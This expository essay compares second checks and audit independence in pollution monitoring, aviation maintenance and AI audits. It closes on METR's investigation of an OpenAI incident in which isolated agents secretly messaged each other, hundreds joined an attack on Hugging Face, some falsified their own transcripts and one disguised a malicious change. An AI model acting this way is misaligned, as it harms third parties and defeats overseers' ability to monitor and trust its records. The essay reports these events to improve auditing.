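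Surprise matters more when someone can quickly hide or correct the problem. A restaurant can clean its kitchen in an afternoon, but an airline can't repair cracks in a fuselage that quickly. Advance notice can even improve an inspection by giving the company time to open panels, find records and make the right staff available. A good compromise is to announce the parts of the inspection that need preparation and to check without warning anything that is easy to change.

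An AI developer normally knows that an audit is coming, because it chooses the release date and has to arrange access. An auditor can still withhold some details, such as which records she will ask for or which employees she will interview. Brundage and colleagues also propose continuous automated monitoring and reviews after major changes or serious incidents, so that checking is not limited to the main audit.

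### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half kept the usual system, and a random draw put the others under new rules:

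- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- A separate team visited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the separate team.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but the separate measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

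This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers randomly assigned factories to the two systems and compared the auditors' measurements with a second set. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Auditors on a fixed fee may still copy last year's figures if nobody checks their work, and checks may make auditors more careful even when the factory pays them. A regulator who adopted only the central pool should not expect the same result.

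In the factory audits that Short, Toffel and Hugill studied, auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

Despite this evidence, letting companies hire and pay their own auditors has practical advantages. The company benefits from the certificate, so it seems fair that the company, rather than taxpayers, should pay for it. It can choose an auditor who understands its technology and start as soon as it is ready. Staff may speak more openly to someone they know and trust. And in theory, an auditor who signs false reports will lose her reputation, and clients will no longer value her signature.

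The argument from reputation works only if outsiders can find out that a report was false, and if clients want an auditor outsiders trust. In Gujarat, factories wanted readings below the limit, and before the experiment nobody routinely repeated the measurements, so an honest auditor would have had trouble finding clients.

Even a famous auditor may find it hard to offend a valuable client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had consulting fees to lose as well as audit fees, and it sometimes had to judge arrangements it had helped design.

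The other arguments for company payment are stronger, but most of them don't require the company to choose the auditor. A regulator can charge companies a fee and assign auditors from a list of people with the right expertise. The company still pays, but an auditor no longer wins its next contract by being lenient. The regulator would need enough qualified auditors and would have to assign them quickly, or companies could fairly complain about delays.

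The problem gets worse when a company's own employees do the inspecting. The FAA let Boeing employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39 percent of these employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Even excellent engineers could find it hard to delay their own employer's product.

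### Paying for AI audits

The organisations that assess AI systems get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the whole industry. They consider insurers and regulators especially promising but don't recommend a specific model, because there has been little research on how well the alternatives work.

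Insurers have a good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover. But if a policy excludes a catastrophe, or caps the payout far below the damage, the insurer has little financial reason to pay for a thorough check of that risk. A levy avoids this problem, although whoever spends the money still needs to be independent of the companies.

An AI auditor also needs access, so changing who pays would not be enough. Developers take part in most assessments voluntarily and can refuse to work with the same assessor next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. An auditor with a generous charity grant can feel this pressure as much as one the developer pays.

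The paper proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move either way between auditors and AI companies. These rules are sensible, but a long cooling-off period would keep some of the best-qualified people out of a small field for a while. The paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI systems.

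The small number of auditors also makes random assignment harder than it was in Gujarat. If only two organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, choosing between them at random changes little. A regulator could still choose the auditor, set the fee, and guarantee the auditor access whatever it reports. Repeating an auditor's measurements is also harder. Anyone with the right equipment can check the smoke from a chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

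Repeating a sample of the checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy for now. A second team could rerun some of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, or separately interview a few of the same employees. This would make a false or careless report riskier for the auditor, though the auditor would still have reasons to please the developer.

### A procedure for the second check

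The procedure below combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and it costs much more than a second signature, so an employer should use it where missing a problem would be most dangerous.

1. **Pick a checker who has no stake in the first result.** She should not have done the original work, trained the inspector or report to him. If a company is under audit, someone else should choose her and guarantee her fee before anyone knows the result.

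2. **Give her the requirements but not the findings.** She needs to know what area to cover and what counts as a defect. She should not see the inspector's notes, stickers or ticks until she has written down her own results. If the inspector marks the aircraft itself, someone can photograph and remove the marks before she starts.

3. **Have her use a different method.** On a fuselage seam, she might use an eddy-current probe where the inspector used a flashlight. In an AI audit, she might write her own test requests instead of repeating the auditor's, or use an AI tool to search for problems. The method should not share the weakness of the original one. A second camera pointed at the front of a bulkhead won't help if the crack is behind it. If no other method is available, she can at least start from the opposite end and work from a separate description of the area.

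4. **Investigate every defect that either person reports.** A supervisor should not settle a disagreement by asking which of them feels more confident. He should send the doubtful item for the best test available, and record whether the person who missed the defect had overlooked it or misjudged it.

5. **Measure again a random sample of the items that both people passed.** The supervisor should draw the sample after both have signed, so that neither knows which items it will include. They should know in advance that he will do it, because part of the purpose is to discourage careless work.

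Suppose two people have passed several thousand fasteners, and the supervisor has 59 of them removed and examined under a microscope. If all 59 are sound, he can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the passed fasteners are cracked, as long as the microscope would have shown any crack. That sample is large enough to expose a checker who signed off a badly cracked row without looking at it, but far too small to show that an aircraft has no cracks left, since 5 percent of 3,000 fasteners is 150.

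## Checking the record or checking the thing

A record check confirms that somebody signed for the work, without examining the work itself. A supervisor does a record check when he opens the file, sees that two people signed for every fastener, and stops there. If he puts the fasteners under a microscope, he is examining the work. Auditors do a lot of record checks, and an auditor who planned to look at equipment can easily end up reading about it instead.

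### How an inspection turns into paperwork

Suppose an auditor has two days at an airline's maintenance base. She can look through the signatures on 300 job cards in a morning. To examine the repairs behind ten of those cards, she needs the aircraft on the ground, a mechanic to open the panels, and someone who can judge what is inside. Yet her report may look more thorough if it lists 300 job cards reviewed than if it lists 10 repairs examined.

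Problems with documents are also easier to fix. An airline can replace a mechanic's out-of-date training certificate within weeks by sending him on a course and emailing the new certificate. If mechanics regularly work without the right tools, the airline may have to buy equipment, change its schedules and argue about the cost for months. An auditor who wants her visit to lead to action and a manager who wants to close her findings both have reasons to prefer a finding about the certificate.

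In the paper "Audit masquerade", the safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions from audits. The notes to Hutchinson's interview on the podcast The Safety of Work describe a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. Audits could still help without physical changes, since better training can also prevent accidents. But a guard over a blade protects even workers who have never read the procedure. Hutchinson's answer to whether audits improve the safety of work is "Possibly, but it depends."

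Completing a corrective action doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Audit of Resolution of Safety Deficiencies* (2003), the US Energy Department's Office of Inspector General checked whether managers had carried out planned safety fixes on schedule, but not whether the fixes had worked. The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General (2017) examined whether employers had corrected violations found by OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. The office estimated that OSHA had not ensured adequate and timely correction of 12,808 violations, or 16 percent of those it cited in fiscal year 2015.

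People also prepare for what they expect an auditor to check. If a site manager has one free afternoon before an audit and expects the auditor to stay in the office, he will probably update his risk assessments rather than repair a loose handrail. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a paper on audits of workplace-safety systems, lists "paperwork for the sake of the audit" among the audits' failures and argues that preparing for audits distracts organisations from making work safe.

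Audits of this kind suit some organisations better than others. In *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits*, Le Coze and Dupré discuss a study by Chaplin and Hale of a safety rating system at a petrochemical company. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about auditing, but they thought the system was designed for organisations used to paperwork and would work less well in small ones, or where staff constantly have to improvise. A small workshop could do excellent repairs and still fail such an audit because it kept no written records.

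Auditors may also focus on paperwork because they are looking for something other than danger. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for insulation in private homes. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, write that the programme's auditors at first looked mainly for fraud. They relied on documents, and less than 1 percent of installations were inspected. Within about a year of the programme's announcement, four young installers had died, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil insulation. An auditor could confirm from documents that a claim was genuine without learning how the installer was attaching the foil.

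### When the record and the work disagree

A record can mislead an auditor even when everyone is honest. Someone may do a job badly and accurately record that they did it. Someone may sign for a job that nobody did, or do a job and never record it.

*Maintenance Probe US-3530 Accuracy Concerns* (2026) describes a Boeing 737 with cracks in a frame at the rear of an engine's turbine. The report comes from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from people in aviation. One maintenance base recorded the cracks, then recorded them again 55 days later. They were close to the size limit. A second base inspected the engine with an eddy-current probe and recorded "no defects found". That base had also recorded no findings in an inspection on day 87.

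Cracks don't heal, so the person reviewing the entry stopped the aircraft from returning to service. Another inspector explained that the second base had used an approved probe that was less sensitive than the first base's. Managers accepted the result because the inspector had followed the job card, and they released the aircraft.

If this account is right, nobody signed falsely. The inspector used an approved tool and recorded what he found, and an auditor who read only his entry would have seen a properly completed inspection. But the managers had two contradictory results, and they could not tell whether the engine was cracked from the fact that the inspector had followed the card. They could have repeated the inspection with the more sensitive probe. The report is only one person's version, and NASA has not verified it.

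People can unintentionally sign for work that nobody did, much as the FAA inspector nearly left part of his area unchecked. A mechanic who signs for 40 steps at the end of a shift may include one that he wrongly thought a colleague had done.

Mechanics sometimes knowingly sign inaccurate records. When Alan Hobbs and Ann Williamson surveyed aircraft mechanics in Australia, a sizeable minority admitted signing for a task before finishing it. Nick McDonald and colleagues surveyed maintenance staff in Europe, and many said they had not followed the written procedure on their most recent task. The true numbers could be higher, since people may not admit everything in a survey. The surveys also don't show how often the aircraft was less safe as a result. A mechanic may use a better method but sign for the official one, in which case the repair is sound even though the record is wrong. If ten mechanics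 all skip the same step, an auditor should find out whether the step is useful and whether they have the tools for it before recommending discipline.

When records are missing, people may make a different mistake and assume that nothing happened. One mission before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a NASA report put the chance of insulating foam coming off a particular area of the fuel tank at 1 percent. According to Rae and Alexander, the calculation counted flights with no record of lost foam as having lost none, although on many flights nobody had observed or recorded the foam's condition. It also left out several known losses. A later review put the chance of losing foam from the left side of that area at about 10 percent. On Columbia's last mission, foam from there struck the wing and fatally damaged the shuttle.

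### What 44 accident reports show about audits

In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) searched 44 major-accident reports for statements about what might have happened if things had gone differently, such as a statement that an audit could have revealed a danger but didn't. They identified nine kinds of audit failure and sorted them into four groups.

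| What an audit should help people do | How the audits fell short |
|---|---|
| Understand threats accurately | They misjudged how much a threat mattered |
| Act in time | They did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse |
| Manage problems effectively | People were confused about the audits' purpose and scope |
| Focus on the right threats | They neglected critical hazards, favoured paperwork over operations, or missed threats while praising the site |

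Hutchinson and colleagues call it "failing silently" when an audit misses a threat and praises the site's performance. This can be worse than having no audit, because a manager who might otherwise worry about an old pipe now has a reason to stop worrying and spend the money elsewhere.

A study of accident reports can't show how often audits fail, because it leaves out the audits that prevented accidents. If an auditor notices a corroded pipe and the plant replaces it, nobody writes an accident report. Such a study also can't show whether audits that concentrate on paperwork make accidents more likely. If 80 percent of the sites that had accidents had audits of this kind, but so did 80 percent of all other sites, the figure wouldn't be evidence that these audits raise the risk. Le Coze and Dupré quote a remark that most organisations operate in a "degraded mode" most of the time, so investigators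 who look hard enough after an accident will usually find something wrong.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a warning seem more obvious than it was. Even so, the reports show that a site can pass an audit while it has a very serious problem, and auditors can use the list of failures to identify some problems to guard against.

After one investigation, French authorities asked why nobody did this kind of work before an accident. Le Coze and Dupré think ordinary audits can't do the same job because they examine an organisation's formal structure and miss much of how people really work. Their criticism is reasonable, but an auditor's task is also harder in one respect. An investigator knows which part failed, while an auditor would need years to understand every part of a refinery in the same depth.

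### Checks that reassure without revealing anything

Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that reveals too little about real problems to justify the confidence it gives people. People do a check that they believe could find problems, and afterwards they are at least as confident as before. The term doesn't cover cases where nobody did a check, or where a check revealed the danger but nobody acted.

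Examining the thing itself does not always prevent this. GS Yuasa, which made batteries for the Boeing 787, put every battery through a CT scanner to look for debris and for wrinkles inside the cells. It rejected fewer than 1 percent of the batteries it inspected. After two battery failures in January 2013, investigators found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either. They took apart batteries from aircraft in service and found many defects. If the factory had scanned a few batteries with known debris inside, it could have found the problem before it sold any.

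Rae and Alexander suggest that people are more likely to do empty checks when they already believe strongly that a system is safe, when they care more about compliance than about danger, or when they have no time or money to fix what they find. They present these causes as hypotheses because they studied only four major accidents, and did so in hindsight.

Probative blindness is also hard to recognise before an accident. Even an excellent audit of a safe site will leave the managers as confident as before, so unchanged beliefs don't prove that the audit was uninformative. An auditor can instead ask what she would have seen if the danger had been present. With the battery scanner, she would have seen the same picture.

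### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe. Not long before, engineers had prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

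Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those who produced the safety case had believed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Rae and Alexander explain that people saw the safety case as a way to collect evidence for confidence they already had, and so missed a chance to assess the risks of an ageing and heavily modified aircraft. Their confidence was understandable, because Nimrods had been flying since the 1960s. But the aircraft had changed since then, so its early years without a fire of this kind were weak evidence that the modified version was safe.

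An auditor who checked only that the safety case existed and had the right signatures would have found nothing wrong. Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left many of the hazards unresolved, so an auditor who read the safety case carefully could have counted them and seen that the work was unfinished.

Inspecting the aircraft might not have been enough either. The pipe was where the approved design put it, so an inspector who compared the aircraft with its drawings would have passed the pipe. To recognise the danger, someone had to look at the area around the pipe and ask where leaking fuel would go and whether the pipe was hot enough to ignite it.

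Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander thought he had overlooked the confusion a new name would cause, but agreed that the wording matters. An engineer who has to show an aircraft is safe may look for different evidence from one who has to work out how it could catch fire.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the left side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the aircraft climbed through about 14,830 feet. The plug was a panel, 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, that filled an unused exit opening. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and the aircraft landed safely with eight people slightly injured.

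The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. On flights before the accident, the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch, too little to notice in a routine preflight inspection.

While building the aircraft, Boeing staff had opened the plug to reach rivets that needed repair, and they had to remove the bolts to do so. The plug's installation had already passed inspection, so Boeing's rules required a removal record listing what came off and the work and inspections needed to restore it, but nobody made one. Somebody later closed the plug without the bolts, and no quality inspector checked it. Staff rarely opened plugs, and nobody with experience of the work was on duty when this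 one was opened or closed. None of the staff said they knew who had opened it.

An auditor could have compared every removal record in the factory with the aircraft and still missed this fault, because nobody had recorded this removal. The earlier approval of the plug would have misled her too. It may well have been accurate when the inspector signed it, but it stopped being accurate when someone removed the bolts.

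Someone who looked at the closed plug could have noticed the problem, because a photograph from Boeing shows that the places for its attachment hardware were empty. But an inspector would have had to look before workers covered the plug with the cabin's interior panels, and would have needed a reason to recheck a part that had already passed.

The rivet repair could have provided that reason. Mechanics had to open the plug to do it, so a reviewer who knew this could have asked for the removal record, found that there wasn't one, and sent someone to check the bolts.

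Better detection alone might not have fixed the factory's underlying problem. For at least ten years before the accident, staff had not properly followed Boeing's procedure for removing parts, and Boeing had documents showing this. The NTSB found that the procedure was unclear and difficult to use, and that Boeing's on-the-job training was insufficient. The FAA had accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but they didn't work, and the FAA's audit planning and record systems were too poor to identify recurring problems. If an auditor had found another missing removal record in 2023, Boeing might simply have added another corrective action.

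### Why auditors still need records

Some evidence exists only in records. Once a factory has sealed a joint, an inspector can't see whether someone cleaned the surfaces first. A food inspector can't measure how hot last week's chicken got in the oven, and an AI auditor can't repeat a test on a model version the developer has deleted.

Records also make it possible to trace a fault. If a batch of bolts turns out to be brittle, an airline with good records can find the aircraft that use those bolts. Without good records, it may have to inspect its whole fleet.

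The latest inspection of the cracked turbine frame looked fine by itself, and the reviewer became suspicious only because the first base had written down its earlier findings. The reviewer suggested that inspectors doing follow-up inspections record the current size of any damage instead of writing phrases like "inspected and found to be in limits". An inspector who has to enter a crack's length beside the previous measurement can hardly overlook that the crack has apparently vanished.

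The missing removal record for the door plug showed that the process had failed, but only because Boeing required a record whenever someone opened a plug that had passed inspection. After the accident, the NTSB recommended clearer rules on when staff need a removal record, and asked the FAA to keep audit records for more than five years so that its inspectors can spot recurring problems.

### Sampling in both directions

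Financial auditors use a company's records without trusting them completely. When they check its stock, they pick some items from the ledger and look for them in the warehouse, which can reveal recorded stock that doesn't exist. They also pick some items in the warehouse and look for them in the ledger, which can reveal stock that nobody recorded.

An aircraft auditor can do the same. For the first sample, she gets a complete list of recorded jobs, picks some at random, and has someone examine the work. She should choose the jobs herself, because a manager may pick the best ones.

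For the second sample, she picks places on the aircraft before she sees any paperwork. She looks for signs of recent work at each one, such as fresh sealant or scratched screw heads, and asks for the matching record. She can also start from parts that mechanics took from the storeroom, or from a repair that required removing something else first.

| What went wrong | Sample from record to object | Sample from object to record |
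|---|---|---|
| Someone did poor work and recorded it honestly | Can find it, if the examiner's method is sensitive enough | Can find it, if she examines the work as well as asking for the record |
| Someone signed for work that nobody did | Can find it, if the work would have left a trace | Can find it, if she compares the object with the signed record |
| Someone did work and never recorded it | Cannot find it | Can find it, if the work left some trace |
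| Staff followed an approved design that is dangerous | Will probably miss it | Will probably miss it |

The last row describes the Nimrod. When an aircraft matches its paperwork, comparing the two more often won't reveal a flaw in the design, so someone has to question the design itself.

OSHA developed a sampling protocol and software for on-site audits of employers' injury records because the audits would otherwise take too many resources for widespread use. An auditor who starts from an employer's list of injuries can check whether each entry is accurate, but to find injuries the employer left out, she needs another source, such as conversations with workers.

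Random samples are better at exposing common failures than at finding a single fault. Suppose a new aircraft has 1,000 places that workers might have opened, and one of those places has unrecorded work. An auditor who picks 59 places at random has about a 6 percent chance of including it. If she does the same on 50 aircraft, each with one such fault, she has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the faults. She could therefore discover that a factory sometimes fails to record work, but would probably miss the fault on any particular aircraft.

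To improve her chances on a single aircraft, she should also check the places where a mistake would be most dangerous, especially those that workers will soon cover up or may have opened for a nearby repair. She should report these results separately, because they don't represent the aircraft as a whole. If she finds unrecorded work, she should draw new samples in both directions a few months after the factory reports fixing the problem.

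## Setting the scope, access and time of an AI audit

An AI auditor has more trouble specifying what she is auditing than an airline auditor, who can name the aircraft she wants to see. An AI developer usually has many versions of its models at once. Some are for the public, some are for particular customers, and some are only for the company's own staff and are often allowed to do more than the public version. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers take her favourable report as a verdict on the whole company.

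A model's behavior can also depend on what the developer adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters that block certain requests and answers, and tools like web search. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help cause harm when a program lets it take many actions in a row, but strong controls can keep the risk low even if the model has worrying abilities. An auditor therefore has to turn the filters off to find the worst a model could do, but leave them on to see how it will behave for customers.

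The audit should also cover security, because a company might protect its public product well but its model weights badly. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading developers have had research secrets stolen.

### What outsiders get today

An auditor with black-box access sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer would. White-box access includes the model's internals and its training, and grey-box access is anything in between. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), a developer's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors grey-box access, and independent researchers and users black-box access.

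One of the trusted outsiders is METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. Its *Featured Research* page lists several projects with developers in 2026. In one of them, METR looked for weaknesses by attacking the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it access and free use of their models.

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The evidence included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to tell readers where its conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. Anthropic supplied all three kinds of evidence in writing or in conversation, so an auditor who relied on them alone would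 be doing a record check.

METR got much closer to the systems it was studying after an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer, on a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

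| | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Records | The agents' messages, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning |
| Models | Use of one model involved in the attack, but not of the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about a period that OpenAI chose; nothing on its safeguards or planned fixes |
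| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

METR's investigation took place after an incident, but the arrangements were similar to those of an audit before a release. OpenAI decided whether to let the investigators in, which dates they could study and what they could publish. METR says the text notes any removal by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions. It also says it knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

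A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after an aircraft crash. The commenter seems right that OpenAI held the power. But OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them data that showed how incomplete its first selection had been, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do.

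Six days was also a short time for the subject. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including how training led to the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Four levels of assurance

Someone who reads that a model "passed an independent audit" can't tell whether the auditor spent three weeks sending it requests or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. At higher levels, auditors see more and accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

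| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Standard tests of one system revealed no dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
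| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release rules | Problems in systems she did not sample; long-running concealment; secret training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to every model, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has done no large training run that auditors don't know about | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
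| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise visits, checks on the computer hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

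AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, mainly because auditors lack the tools. To rule out a secret model, for example, they would have to account for how the company uses its computing power, which is technically hard. At AAL-4 they would also need hardware that produces proof of what it has run, and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Researchers have built some of the pieces. OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tested a way for a developer and an outside tester to run an evaluation without seeing each other's secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues guessed in January 2026 that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

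The levels are useful for preventing a short audit from being mistaken for a long one. But like Swain and Guttmann's levels of dependence, they rely on judgement, in this case about what access makes possible. More access also doesn't always come with more time. The investigators at OpenAI read raw transcripts and questioned staff, as an auditor might at AAL-2, but spent less time on site than an auditor would at AAL-1.

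Developers themselves describe a more modest role for outside scrutiny. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model by their own methods, or add expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety work rather than replace it, and its account does not cover broader auditing or legal compliance.

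The two proposals differ most over who controls the audit. In the Forum's version, the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, based on what it thinks is useful. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria, widen the scope when something worries them, and draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses access without a good reason. The Forum is right that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do this work. Those are good reasons for auditors to talk to internal teams, but they don't justify letting the developer choose what auditors examine.

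The Forum sensibly suggests that an assessor who can't repeat every test repeat those with surprising results, those most important for safety, and those where the model came close to a limit. She should also repeat a few at random, because an assessor who looked only at results close to a limit would have had little reason to check the battery factory's scanner.

### Who will have to have an audit

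Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act applies to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028 they must hire an outside auditor every year.

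The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that she read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days of receiving it, and describe and justify what it removed. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

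The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the company writes for itself. The law doesn't require her to test a model or to finish before its release, so this is not a pre-deployment audit. A company could release a model in February and first show an auditor the paperwork in December. An annual audit can still reveal that a company ignores its own rules, but a company can easily follow its rules if they are vague.

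California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, starting on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The registry may help a company find a competent auditor, but SB 813 doesn't require companies to use one.

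The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Developers who sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

### Seventy thousand messages

An auditor with generous access may not be able to read everything she gets. The agents in the Hugging Face attack left more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 194 hours, but three investigators working six ten-hour days have only 180 hours between them.

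The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word). Even if the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens, one person working full-time at an ordinary reading speed would need more than 30 years to read them all.

Before deciding what to read, the investigators had to check whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the break-in. On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the activity.

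For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search, for any transcript from the exercises that mentioned the place where agents left their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them, the likely author of six more, and neither for the last one.

This is the same check as picking a spot on an aircraft and asking for the matching record. By the calculation used for planted-fault trials, 99 successes out of 100 support a coverage of at least 95 percent, so the sample was just big enough to support METR's conclusion that it had the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. Without the first test, METR might have published a report based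 on a minority of the evidence while believing it had most of the evidence.

The investigators then had AI models do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as agents deceiving people or trying to warn them. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked out relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. AI agents studied the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote summaries. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of transcripts and a few random ones.

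METR thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without the AI analysts' help, but it doesn't trust their results completely. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, so the investigators couldn't check all of those either.

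### Where the comparison with inspection holds

The investigation had the same main weaknesses as an aircraft inspection. The investigators could search only part of the material closely, and what they found depended on what they searched for. An early search for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering found clear cases in 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, but still missed some. Similarly, naming a typical crack on a job card can help inspectors find that kind of crack, at the risk that they miss other defects.

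Thresholds also affected the findings. METR found that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering. In another case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's files with a harmless description. The AI-written summary of the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive, yet a second AI flagged the summary as possibly overstating how worrying the case was.

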